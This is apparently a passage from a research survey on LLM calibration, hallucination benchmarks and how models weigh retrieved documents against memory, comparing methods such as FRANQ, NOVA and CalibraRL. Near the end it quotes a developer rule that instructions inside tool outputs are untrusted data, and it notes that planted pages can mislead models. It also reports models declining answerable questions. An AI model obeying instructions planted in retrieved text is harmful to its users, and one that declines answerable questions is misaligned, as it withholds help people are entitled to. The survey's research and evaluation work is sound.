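The same reasoning applies to mistakes in the answer key. Wei and colleagues kept a question only if two people independently gave the same answer and cited at least two websites between them. They still estimate that about 3% of the questions have problems, some because reputable sources disagree. For example, two well-known sites give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve. If 3% of the marks are wrong, a measured ECE could be off by up to 0.03.

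Wei and colleagues studied calibration on SimpleQA by asking models to state their confidence as a percentage. The models were right more often when they stated higher confidence, but their stated confidence was consistently higher than their accuracy. The researchers also asked each question 100 times and compared the frequency of the most common answer with its accuracy. For o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, frequency and accuracy roughly matched. Both methods measure calibration relative to the world, but only for closed-book answers. They can't show whether a model that is 90% sure of 1937 would still be that sure after reading the article.

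### What counts as a hallucination

*The Hallucinations Leaderboard* (2024) defines hallucinations as outputs that do not match "factual reality or the input context". Both dates for the bridge are hallucinations under this definition, because 1957 is false and 1937 contradicts the article. Other researchers distinguish factual hallucination from faithfulness hallucination, but the two terms are easy to confuse. Ming and colleagues define them correctly in the introduction to *FaithEval*, then swap them in their review of related work.

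Public leaderboards also use the word "hallucination" for different things. Vectara reports the percentage of summaries that contain something the passage doesn't support. In announcing a harder version of the test, Vectara describes this as tracking "factuality" and refers to "factually incorrect information", but the test checks claims only against the passage. A model that adds a true detail to a summary would therefore count as hallucinating.

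Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of closed-book knowledge in more than 40 topics, also has a "hallucination rate", defined here as the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not answer correctly. The rest are mostly questions it declined, so the rate measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists both tests under the heading "Factuality and Truthfulness".

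A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on the other. Before its test was revised in October 2026, Artificial Analysis put Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy at 56%, one point behind the leader, GPT-5.5. Yet Vectara found hallucinations in 13.6% of Gemini 3 Pro's summaries, while the much smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3%. Perhaps models with more knowledge are more likely to add some of it to a summary. Vectara's test can't confirm this because it doesn't record whether the additions are true.

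Even closed-book tests can give different hallucination rates for the same answers. On SimpleQA, GPT-4o answered 60.8% of all questions wrongly and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 36.1%. AA-Omniscience divides wrong answers by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, so by its method the rates would be 98% and 51%. GPT-4o's rate would be so high because it almost never declined to answer.

Web search changes what a factual test measures, even when the questions and marking stay the same. Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of SimpleQA's questions, so a model that can search will often find a page that supports the reference answer. Its score then mostly reflects whether the search works and whether the model reads the page accurately. Fadeeva and colleagues turned SimpleQA into this kind of test by adding five retrieved Wikipedia passages to each question.

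Neither score measures how a model responds to a bad search result. In *ClashEval*, GPT-4o was far more accurate with the original page, but it usually abandoned its correct answers when the page was wrong.

### Scores that reward saying less

Many tests of faithfulness break a response into separate claims and report the share that the source supports. In *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, Santillana (2026) points out that this measure rewards abstention, because a model can get a perfect score by stating one safe fact and leaving out everything else. Calibration error has the same weakness if the evaluator counts only the claims a model makes.

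To measure the omissions, an evaluator needs a complete list of the facts that a good response should include. Santillana found one in Formula 1 racing, where timing data record every pit stop, tyre change and finishing position. Models received these data and explained a team's decisions in English, Spanish or Portuguese. Santillana then calculated

- precision: the share of the model's claims that the data support
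- recall: the share of the relevant facts that the model stated correctly
- F1: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In Portuguese, grok-4.3 had the highest precision of six models at 0.887, only just ahead of GPT-5.5 at 0.886, but its recall was only 0.46 and it had the lowest F1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest precision, 0.815, but made nearly three times as many claims per response and had the highest F1. It also had the lowest precision and the highest F1 in Spanish. The pattern was weaker in English, where grok-4.3 came second on precision and first on F1.

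When Santillana told five of the models to state every fact the data supported, their average recall fell from 0.60 to 0.47, so a lack of instruction does not fully explain their omissions. In a second test, with weather forecasts, the most precise model was again not the most complete.

Vectara's leaderboard guards against one form of this problem by reporting how often each model refuses and by including only models that answer at least 95% of the time in its list of the best. It also reports average summary length. But it doesn't measure whether a summary includes the main points, so a vague summary may score better than a useful one.

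A fair test must include both questions a model should decline and questions it should answer. Most benchmarks use different questions for the two cases, which makes it hard to tell whether a model responded to the documents or to the type of question. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by asking each question twice, once with a passage that contains the answer and once with a version in which only the key information has been changed so that it no longer does. A faithful model should answer the first time and decline the second.

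They tested 39 models and found that most answered too readily. The table shows five results, averaged over the four parts of the benchmark. The last column gives the share of pairs for which the model made both decisions correctly, whether or not its answer was right.

| Model | Answered when it should have declined | Declined when it should have answered | Both decisions right |
|---|---|---|---|
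| Qwen3.5-9B, with reasoning | 17.3% | 8.6% | 74.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 23.0% | 7.5% | 69.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, without reasoning | 27.9% | 6.4% | 66.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, with reasoning | 56.6% | 2.1% | 41.7% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 12.2% | 48.4% | 41.7% |

The last two rows have the same overall score for opposite reasons. Olmo 3 7B would rank first of the five on a test that included only passages without the answer, but it also declined nearly half the questions it should have answered. Reasoning made most of the Qwen models answer more often when they should have declined, but made Qwen3.5-9B do so less often.

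Zhang and colleagues measure faithfulness to the context, so they count a true answer without support there as an error, which they call "internal knowledge leakage". One part of their benchmark uses counterfactual passages, for which the two standards can require different answers. Gemma 4 31B made both decisions correctly for 69.7% of those pairs, but it did so and gave the expected answer for only 34.8%. With the original passages, the figures were 75.7% and 70.7%. If the expected answer is the one in the altered passage, as the design implies, some of the answers that didn't match it may have been true ones from memory.

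The researchers recorded answers rather than confidence, but the same pairs could help separate the two kinds of calibration. For example, an accurate article might give 1937 as the date for the bridge, and an edited version might omit it. With the edited version, a model's confidence that the text supports 1937 should fall to almost zero, but its confidence that 1937 is true should hardly change if it already knows the date.

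### Two labels and independent documents

An evaluator can avoid choosing between the two standards by labelling every answer for both. Perez labelled claims about city neighbourhoods by source and by correctness, and also planted in each test conversation a false statement that contradicted the supplied data. Resistance to these statements varied more between model families and generations than between sizes. It was partly separate from skill at reading the data, so a model could report the supplied figures well and still accept a false claim about them. Perez repeated every case ten times because a single response may not be typical of a model.

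A model can also reach the right answer through unsupported reasoning. In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) had people check each step of 437 chains of reasoning against the documents. Of the chains with at least one unfaithful step, 49.5% still reached the correct answer. An evaluator who records only whether the final answer is right can't distinguish these chains from well-supported ones. The percentage could be quite different in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately chose chains on which automatic judges had disagreed.

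Labelling claims for both support and truth is expensive, and automatic labels can be unreliable. Fadeeva and colleagues, who object that RAG datasets usually judge answers only against the retrieved text, had a model with web search assign both labels. The model was right about 90% of the time when it labelled a claim true, but only about 40% of the time when it labelled one false or unverifiable. The researchers checked all the claims labelled false or unverifiable by hand, which raised overall labelling accuracy from 78% to 91% for one model's answers. Without that check, many true claims would have counted as false, and a well-calibrated model would have looked overconfident.

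Two labels don't help much if they nearly always agree, so the test also needs false documents. But if all the documents are false, a model can do well by always copying them (in FaithEval's counterfactual part) or always ignoring them (in RGB's counterfactual part). Giving each question an accurate document in one trial and a false one in another exposes both strategies.

If the two documents look equally reliable, however, a model that doesn't know the answer can't tell which one to doubt. The best it can do is match its confidence to the share of accurate documents in the collection, as model B did in the first section. To test for more than this, an evaluator needs documents with features that bear on their reliability, such as a date or a named publisher. The evaluator can then change the share of false documents while keeping everything else the same. As that share rises, the model's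 confidence about what the text says should stay the same, but its confidence about what is true should fall, provided it has been told or can work out how reliable the documents are.

### Questions about the future

Forecasting tests a model's calibration relative to the world in a different way. If someone asks in March whether a bill will pass by June, no document available at the time can contain the answer. The model can read news reports and past voting records, but it has to turn them into a probability, which evaluators later compare with whether the bill passed.

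A common way to mark such forecasts is the Brier score, (p − T)², where p is the stated probability and T is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. If the event really has probability q, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term doesn't depend on the forecast, and the first is zero only when p equals q. A forecaster therefore does best by giving an honest probability, unlike in tests where guessing always improves the expected score.

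A forecaster can get a good average Brier score without being well calibrated. Suppose half the questions concern events with a 50% chance of happening and half concern events with a 10% chance. One forecaster always gives 30%, which is perfectly calibrated, and its expected score is 0.21. Another gives 60% for the first group and 10% for the second. It is overconfident about the first group, with an ECE of 0.05, but its expected score is better, at 0.175, because it distinguishes the two groups. A contest that ranks entrants by Brier score would favour the second forecaster, so evaluators interested in calibration need to report it separately.

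Forecasting doesn't remove the influence of documents either. A model that copies a betting market's odds may be well calibrated only because the market is, and a false news report could still mislead it. Researchers who use questions about past events must also make sure the answers aren't in the training data or search results. Forecasts of events that haven't happened yet can't show whether a model would change its answer about a settled fact, such as the bridge's date, after reading a false article.

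### The case for tests with one label

Tests with a single label remain useful because each measures something that some users want. Vectara's test comes close to measuring what someone needs from a faithful summary of a contract. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that RAG was not designed to correct errors in its documents, since it assumes that the model lacks the knowledge and relies on the documents for it. They tested for correction anyway because false news is common on the internet.

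Closed-book tests matter even for models that can search. Artificial Analysis argues that a model needs enough knowledge to search for the right thing. For example, a model asked about an "MCP" server should look up Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, rather than "Multi Client Persistence". A closed-book test also shows whether a model has any knowledge to check a document against.

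Tests can also penalize errors by different amounts. Wei and colleagues suggest giving one point for a correct answer, none for declining and −p for a wrong one. Answering then raises the expected score only if the model's chance of being right is above p/(1 + p), which is 50% when p is 1 and 90% when p is 9. Artificial Analysis uses an index that works like the p = 1 case. With p set to 1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would score −7 on SimpleQA and GPT-4o −23, although GPT-4o answered more questions correctly. A user who can easily check the answers might still prefer GPT-4o.

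In some settings, people disagree about which standard should apply. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues gave models altered evidence from medical trials and asked which treatment worked better. A patient would not want the model to follow the altered evidence, but someone testing whether it can read a trial report might.

Single-label tests need accurate names. HKU Business School's *A New In-Depth Report of AI Large Language Models* treats controlling factual errors and controlling faithfulness errors as separate abilities. Vectara's research paper, *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, likewise describes its leaderboard as a measure of faithfulness. That term is better than "factuality" because it makes clear that a low hallucination rate is not evidence that the summaries are true.

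## Estimating and reporting the two confidences separately

An evaluator who labels every answer for both support and truth can check two confidences, but most systems report only one. Fadeeva and colleagues designed a method, FRANQ, that estimates both in a single calculation. It applies a standard identity to each claim in a model's answer:

P(true) = P(faithful) × P(true | faithful) + P(unfaithful) × P(true | unfaithful)

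Suppose the retrieved passages support a claim with probability 0.9, and that claims like it are true 70% of the time when the passages support them and 50% of the time when they don't. The probability that the claim is true is then

0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.68

The first claim has a confidence of 90% relative to the context and 68% relative to the world. A second claim, which the model probably added from memory, has a 0.05 probability of being supported by the context and a 0.9 probability of being true if unsupported. Its confidence relative to the world is 0.05 × 0.7 + 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.89. Software that checks only for support would flag the second claim, although it is more likely to be true than the first.

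### How FRANQ estimates each part

For long answers, the method works as follows:

1. GPT-4o splits the answer into single claims and finds the words that express each one.
2. AlignScore, a small classifier that checks whether one text supports another, compares each claim with the passages. Its score serves as P(faithful).
3. For the "faithful" branch, the method multiplies the probabilities that the model gave to the claim's tokens with the passages in its context.
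4. For the "unfaithful" branch, it runs the same answer through the model again without the passages and multiplies the new token probabilities. The model doesn't write a new answer.
5. It uses labelled examples to convert both products into realistic probabilities, then combines everything with the formula.

The conversion is necessary because the product of token probabilities shrinks with every token. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give 0.35, even if claims with that score are nearly always true. Fadeeva and colleagues use isotonic regression, which fits a step function from raw scores to the share of true claims, with the constraint that a higher score never gets a lower probability. Their main version fits one function to supported claims and another to unsupported ones, since the formula uses the probability of truth within each group.

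For short answers, the researchers replace both products with measures of how much the model's sampled answers differ in meaning. As a result, they don't run the model without documents in this version.

The test of the long version used answers to 76 questions, each with three Wikipedia passages. The prompt specified equal numbers of claims from the passages and from the model's own knowledge, so the labels for support and truth often differed. In the answers from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, 91% of claims were true but the passages supported only 37%, so at least 54% were true but unsupported.

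Fitting separate functions reduced the ECE of FRANQ's estimates for this model from 0.44 to 0.03. However, so many of the claims were true that a constant score of just over 90% would also have a very low ECE. The AUROC was 0.64, so the estimates only weakly separated true claims from false ones. On four collections of short questions, FRANQ's average AUROC was 0.80, compared with 0.79 for the best single measure. FRANQ usually ranked first or second in the researchers' comparisons across models, but its advantage was small for short answers.

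### Whether the split can detect a false document

The article about the Golden Gate Bridge clearly supports 1957, so P(faithful) is close to 1 and the result depends almost entirely on P(true | faithful). FRANQ normally estimates this from the model's confidence with the article in its context. That confidence can be high because the article is clear, even if the article is wrong. Calibration doesn't solve this, because if 95% of the high-scoring supported claims in the labelled examples were true, the method will assign every such claim a probability of about 95%, including the false one about 1957.

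Fadeeva and colleagues tested FRANQ with false documents by having GPT-4o rewrite half the retrieved passages with plausible errors, such as altered dates. The best estimate of whether a supported claim was true now came from the probability the model gave it without the documents. A model that has learned that the bridge opened in 1937 should give 1957 a low probability without the article. Using this estimate, FRANQ scored 0.48 on a measure of how much a system's accuracy improves when it rejects its least certain answers, where 0 is no better than random. The best general measure scored 0.45. AlignScore alone scored −0.03, so whether the documents supported a claim no longer helped predict whether it was true.

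But the researchers made this change for a test in which they knew that half the passages were corrupted, and a real system would have to choose its measure without that information. With ordinary passages, the probability without documents was a poor guide to which supported answers were true (AUROC 0.66, compared with 0.78 for FRANQ's usual measure). This is likely because a claim can have a low probability without the document either when the model has learned something that contradicts it or when the model never learned the fact. A true report of last week's election result could get as low a probability as the false date for the bridge.

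The estimate also has to be independent of the document. In long answers, FRANQ's second pass removes the passages but keeps the earlier part of the answer. If the first sentence has already repeated 1957, later claims that depend on that date may still look likely. The problem is more obvious in the protocol from *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026), which asks for the model's remembered answer while the document is still visible. The paper acknowledges that this answer is not document-free. Asking the question in a separate conversation would avoid the problem in both cases.

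Another approach estimates whether the search found the right source. *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction* (Geissler, Carella and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that first keeps only passages likely to come from the correct source, then uses a classifier to estimate whether the answer is consistent with them. This method can detect a page about the wrong bridge, but not an error in the right page, because an answer that repeats the error passes both checks.

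### Training a model to follow rules about noisy passages

FRANQ leaves the model unchanged, but it needs token probabilities, which many commercial products don't provide. In *NOVA*, Liu and colleagues instead trained models to write down a better confidence. They wanted the models to follow three rules:

- If false passages create a conflict, give the same answer and confidence as without any documents.
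- If some passages are irrelevant, respond as if they weren't there.
- If no passage helps, answer from memory.

The researchers gave each model HotpotQA questions with three passages each and sampled several responses to each question. In each response, the model had to judge whether each passage answered the question and whether the passages agreed on an answer, then give its own answer and confidence. The researchers discarded responses with wrong judgments about the passages or no clear use of the rules. For each question, they kept the remaining response with the lowest Brier score, and they fine-tuned the model on about 2,000 such examples.

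This selection could encourage overconfidence. Suppose a model answers a question correctly half the time, and it gives one right answer at 90% confidence and one wrong answer at 60%. Their Brier scores are 0.01 and 0.36, so the filter keeps the right answer, and the model doesn't learn from this example that it is wrong half the time. In practice, NOVA still reduced calibration error substantially. The table gives the average ECE over four question collections with passages the researchers constructed.

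| Model | Ordinary prompt | Rules in the prompt | Trained on answers and confidences only | NOVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Llama 8B | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Qwen 7B | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.34 |

Putting the rules in the prompt already helped every model. Training on answers and confidences without the written judgments made both DeepSeek models worse, so the judgments seem important to the method. NOVA also helped with passages from an ordinary search, reducing ECE by 39% on average. ECE fell from 0.47 to 0.19 for Llama but only from 0.55 to 0.42 for the DeepSeek-R1 Qwen model. After training, most of these models were still badly calibrated relative to the world.

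The training data also had no examples that contained only false passages. Some examples combined a correct passage with at least one false one, some combined a correct passage with unhelpful ones, and some had no useful passage at all. If a user pastes in a single article that dates the bridge to 1957, no other passage contradicts it, and NOVA does little to train the model to doubt it.

### When a model should fall back on memory

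Liu and colleagues argue that a model should return to its original confidence when passages conflict, because it can't reliably tell which one is right. Bayes' rule supports this when two independent, equally reliable sources give opposite answers and no other answer is possible, because the two cancel out. But if two sources support one answer and only one supports the other, returning to the original confidence discards the evidence from the extra source.

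The rule can fail badly when a document is newer than the model's training data. Suppose a city elected a new mayor after the model was trained, and a search returns an old page naming the previous mayor and a recent one naming the new mayor. A model that follows the rule gives the previous mayor's name, with the same confidence it had before the search. It should instead use the dates and rely on the recent page.

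Even without any pages, a model's fallback confidence in a fact should be lower the older its knowledge is and the faster that kind of fact changes. If a city replaces its mayor in one year out of four on average, a model that was 95% sure of the name two years ago should now be about 53% sure (0.95 × 0.75²). Its confidence in the bridge's opening date doesn't need to fall.

The evaluation of NOVA was unlikely to reveal this problem. Its question collections date from 2018 to 2023, and most of their answers don't change. Lai and Huang's tests, described earlier, did include recent events, and a prompt that gave priority to the model's own knowledge helped much less with those than with older events.

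### Rewarding confidence that matches accuracy

Reinforcement learning can reward a model for good calibration directly. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CalibraRL*, trained two small models to answer questions from five Wikipedia passages or reply "I don't know". They used the average probability of an answer's tokens as its confidence c. With y equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward for answering was

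2y − 1 − 0.5 × (c − y)²

At 90% confidence, the reward is 0.995 for a right answer and −1.405 for a wrong one. At 30%, it is 0.755 for a right answer and −1.045 for a wrong one. For a given accuracy, the average reward is highest when the confidence c equals that accuracy, for the same reason that an honest forecast gets the best expected Brier score.

The reward for declining to answer a question depends on the model's other attempts at it. The method starts by treating every accuracy as equally likely, then uses those attempts to calculate q, the probability that the model's accuracy on this question is below 50%. The reward for declining is 0.5 × (2q − 1). This is 0.44 if one of six attempts was right, which makes q 0.94, and −0.44 if five of the six were right.

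On three question collections, this training reduced average ECE by 31%. For Llama 3 8B on Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches, ECE fell from 0.32 to 0.19. Judging by the accuracy figures Zhang and colleagues report, the model also answered far fewer questions. Before training, with a prompt that allowed it to decline, it answered about 27% of the questions correctly and 37% wrongly. Afterwards, it answered 27% correctly and 12% wrongly, and declined the other 61%. ECE covered only the questions it answered, so part of the improvement may come from declining the hard ones. A version trained only to give correct answers got 50% of all the questions right, about 23 percentage points more.

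The researchers judged correctness against reference answers, which makes truth the target. But they didn't test the models with deliberately false passages, and a model trained only on accurate passages can't learn to doubt a clear text. The same reward could probably teach this if the training data included false passages, because the model would then get the largest penalty for confidently copying one.

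### Comparing a claim under two descriptions

A different way to estimate truth starts with a finished claim. Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, measured how likely a model was to write the claim after a description of factual statements, and how likely it was to write the same claim after a description of false ones. They then calculated

P(true) = σ(log q₁ − log q₀ + a)

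Here q₁ and q₀ are the two likelihoods, σ again converts the total into a probability, and a is the log prior odds that a claim is true. The researchers averaged the log-likelihoods over tokens and over five pairs of descriptions.

The comparison removes influences unrelated to truth. For example, an unusual name makes a claim less likely under both descriptions, so most of its effect cancels. Srey and colleagues prove that calibration error shrinks as the errors in the two log-likelihoods become more closely correlated. If both errors have the same average and a standard deviation of 1, and *a* is correct, the root-mean-square calibration error is at most 0.35 when the errors are uncorrelated and 0.11 when their correlation is 0.9.

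Suppose the average log-likelihood per token is −2.0 after the factual description and −2.6 after the other. The difference of 0.6 gives a 65% probability that the claim is true if half of all claims are true, but only 17% if one in ten is. In experiments, assuming equal shares of true and false claims when the real mix was extreme raised ECE to about 0.4. Entering the correct share reduced it to as little as 0.04.

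They tested the method on nearly 49,000 short statements in eight languages, using models with up to 14 billion parameters. Its average ECE was 0.115, the lowest of any method they compared, and its average AUROC was 0.69. The low ECE came largely from Hindi and Thai, where it was about 0.06 but the AUROC was only 0.58 and 0.60. Scores in those two languages were bunched near 50%, which looks well calibrated when half the statements are true. In English, the AUROC was 0.78, but the ECE was 0.16 and simpler methods did better.

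None of these tests included a document. Like FRANQ's second pass, the method could provide an estimate for supported claims without using the document, but it would also work poorly on facts the model never learned. The comparison should leave the false article out of the context, because the article might raise the likelihood of 1957 under the factual description.

### Whether to follow the text or the truth

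These methods mostly aim for calibration relative to the world. Fadeeva and colleagues argue that, for fact-checking RAG answers, finding false claims matters more than finding unsupported ones. Others want faithfulness to the text. Vectara, for example, tells models not to use their own knowledge in summaries. A faithful answer is easier to check, because the user can compare it with the source. Faithfulness is also the only sensible goal for questions about a private contract or a company's sales figures, which the model can't have learned.

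Following the document is often also the best way to be right about the world, as *ClashEval* found with unaltered pages. This supports giving the document's answer, but not giving it with 100% confidence. A system can repeat every document's answer and still report how often such documents are right, as model B does in the first section.

Each policy fails in different cases:

| Policy | False article about an old fact | Correct article about a recent change |
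|---|---|---|
| Follow the text | Repeats the error | Gives the right answer |
| Prefer memory | Gives the right answer if the model knows it | Gives an outdated answer |
| Report both | Shows the conflict if the model notices it | Shows the conflict, but may cast doubt on a correct article |

Some researchers reject a fixed choice. Sun and colleagues conclude that the same text can help or harm depending on which source of knowledge a task requires. *Parameters vs. Context* (2025) argues that developers should be able to adjust the balance, and introduces a dial for doing so. Let p₀ be a token's probability without the document and p₁ its probability with it. At points where the document makes the model less certain of the next token, the method replaces the usual score with

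α log p₀ + (1 − α)(log p₁ − log p₀)

Setting α to 1 uses only the model's memory, while setting it to 0 favours whatever the document made more likely. A test on Llama 3 8B used altered passages and counted only answers that matched either the model's memory or the passage. Of these, 9.9% matched memory with α at 0 and 71.9% with α at 1, compared with 43.5% without the method.

The dial also has an automatic setting, in which α is the model's uncertainty with the document divided by the sum of its uncertainties with and without it. The method normally acts only when the document has increased uncertainty, so α is then always above 0.5. Memory's total weight in the formula, 2α − 1, is therefore positive, which shifts the answer towards memory. But if a clear, false article makes the model more certain, the method leaves the false answer unchanged.

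### Developers' published guidelines

Companies also have to decide how their models should treat supplied text. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behavior. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi quotes a rule from an early version. Under this rule, quoted text, attached files and tool outputs are untrusted data by default, and the model must treat any instructions in them as information rather than obey them.

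This rule protects users from instructions in a web page that would change the model's behavior, but it doesn't settle how far the model should believe the page's factual claims. An article that dates the bridge to 1957 contains no instructions, so a model could follow the rule perfectly and still repeat the date with 95% confidence. A stricter rule requiring the model to distrust every retrieved fact would defeat much of the purpose of searching.

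Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) explain in *Claude's Constitution* that Anthropic generally prefers good values and judgment to strict rules, because rules often fail to anticipate every situation. They acknowledge that rules are more predictable, make violations easier to identify and are harder to manipulate. They also rank honesty, which they treat as part of being ethical, above helpfulness when the two conflict.

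A model that applies this approach to documents can summarise a contract faithfully and still warn a nurse about a misprinted dose. The drawbacks that Askell and colleagues describe would apply too. A user may not know whether an answer came from the text or from the model's memory, and an evaluator may not know which one the model was supposed to use. A planted page that looks trustworthy could also mislead a model that uses its own judgment, although the page would have even more influence over a model that always followed documents.

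### Reporting both answers

A model that reports both answers doesn't need to guess which one the user wants. It could also attach a confidence to each, perhaps 99% that the article gives 1957 and 97% that the true date is 1937. Evaluators could then check the first number against the article and the second against reliable records.

Luo and colleagues propose a more detailed standard for responses to documents that contain errors. They ask whether the model does the task, whether it flags and corrects the false claim, and whether readers can tell what came from the document and check it for themselves. A model that refuses should suggest an alternative. The researchers also expected models to be more cautious when an error could do more harm, but none of their five models fully met this expectation. The models flagged conflicts about as often in high-stakes tasks as in low-stakes ones. They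 also made it less clear which claims came from the document when the document was written more formally.

Luo and colleagues also found cases where a model rated a document as fully plausible when asked directly but objected to it when asked to use it in a task. Checking the document separately may therefore miss doubts that would appear in the answer.

Reporting both answers also creates false alarms. The models in this study occasionally flagged conflicts in documents generated from correct answers. Even a low rate of false alarms is a problem if most documents are accurate. Suppose 50 of 1,000 documents are wrong, and a model flags 60% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones. It will flag 30 wrong documents and about 48 right ones, so most of its warnings will be mistaken. If the model words every warning as a flat correction, users will soon learn to ignore them. A calibrated model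 would report a probability of about 61% that a flagged document is right, which gives users a reason to check the document but not to reject it outright.
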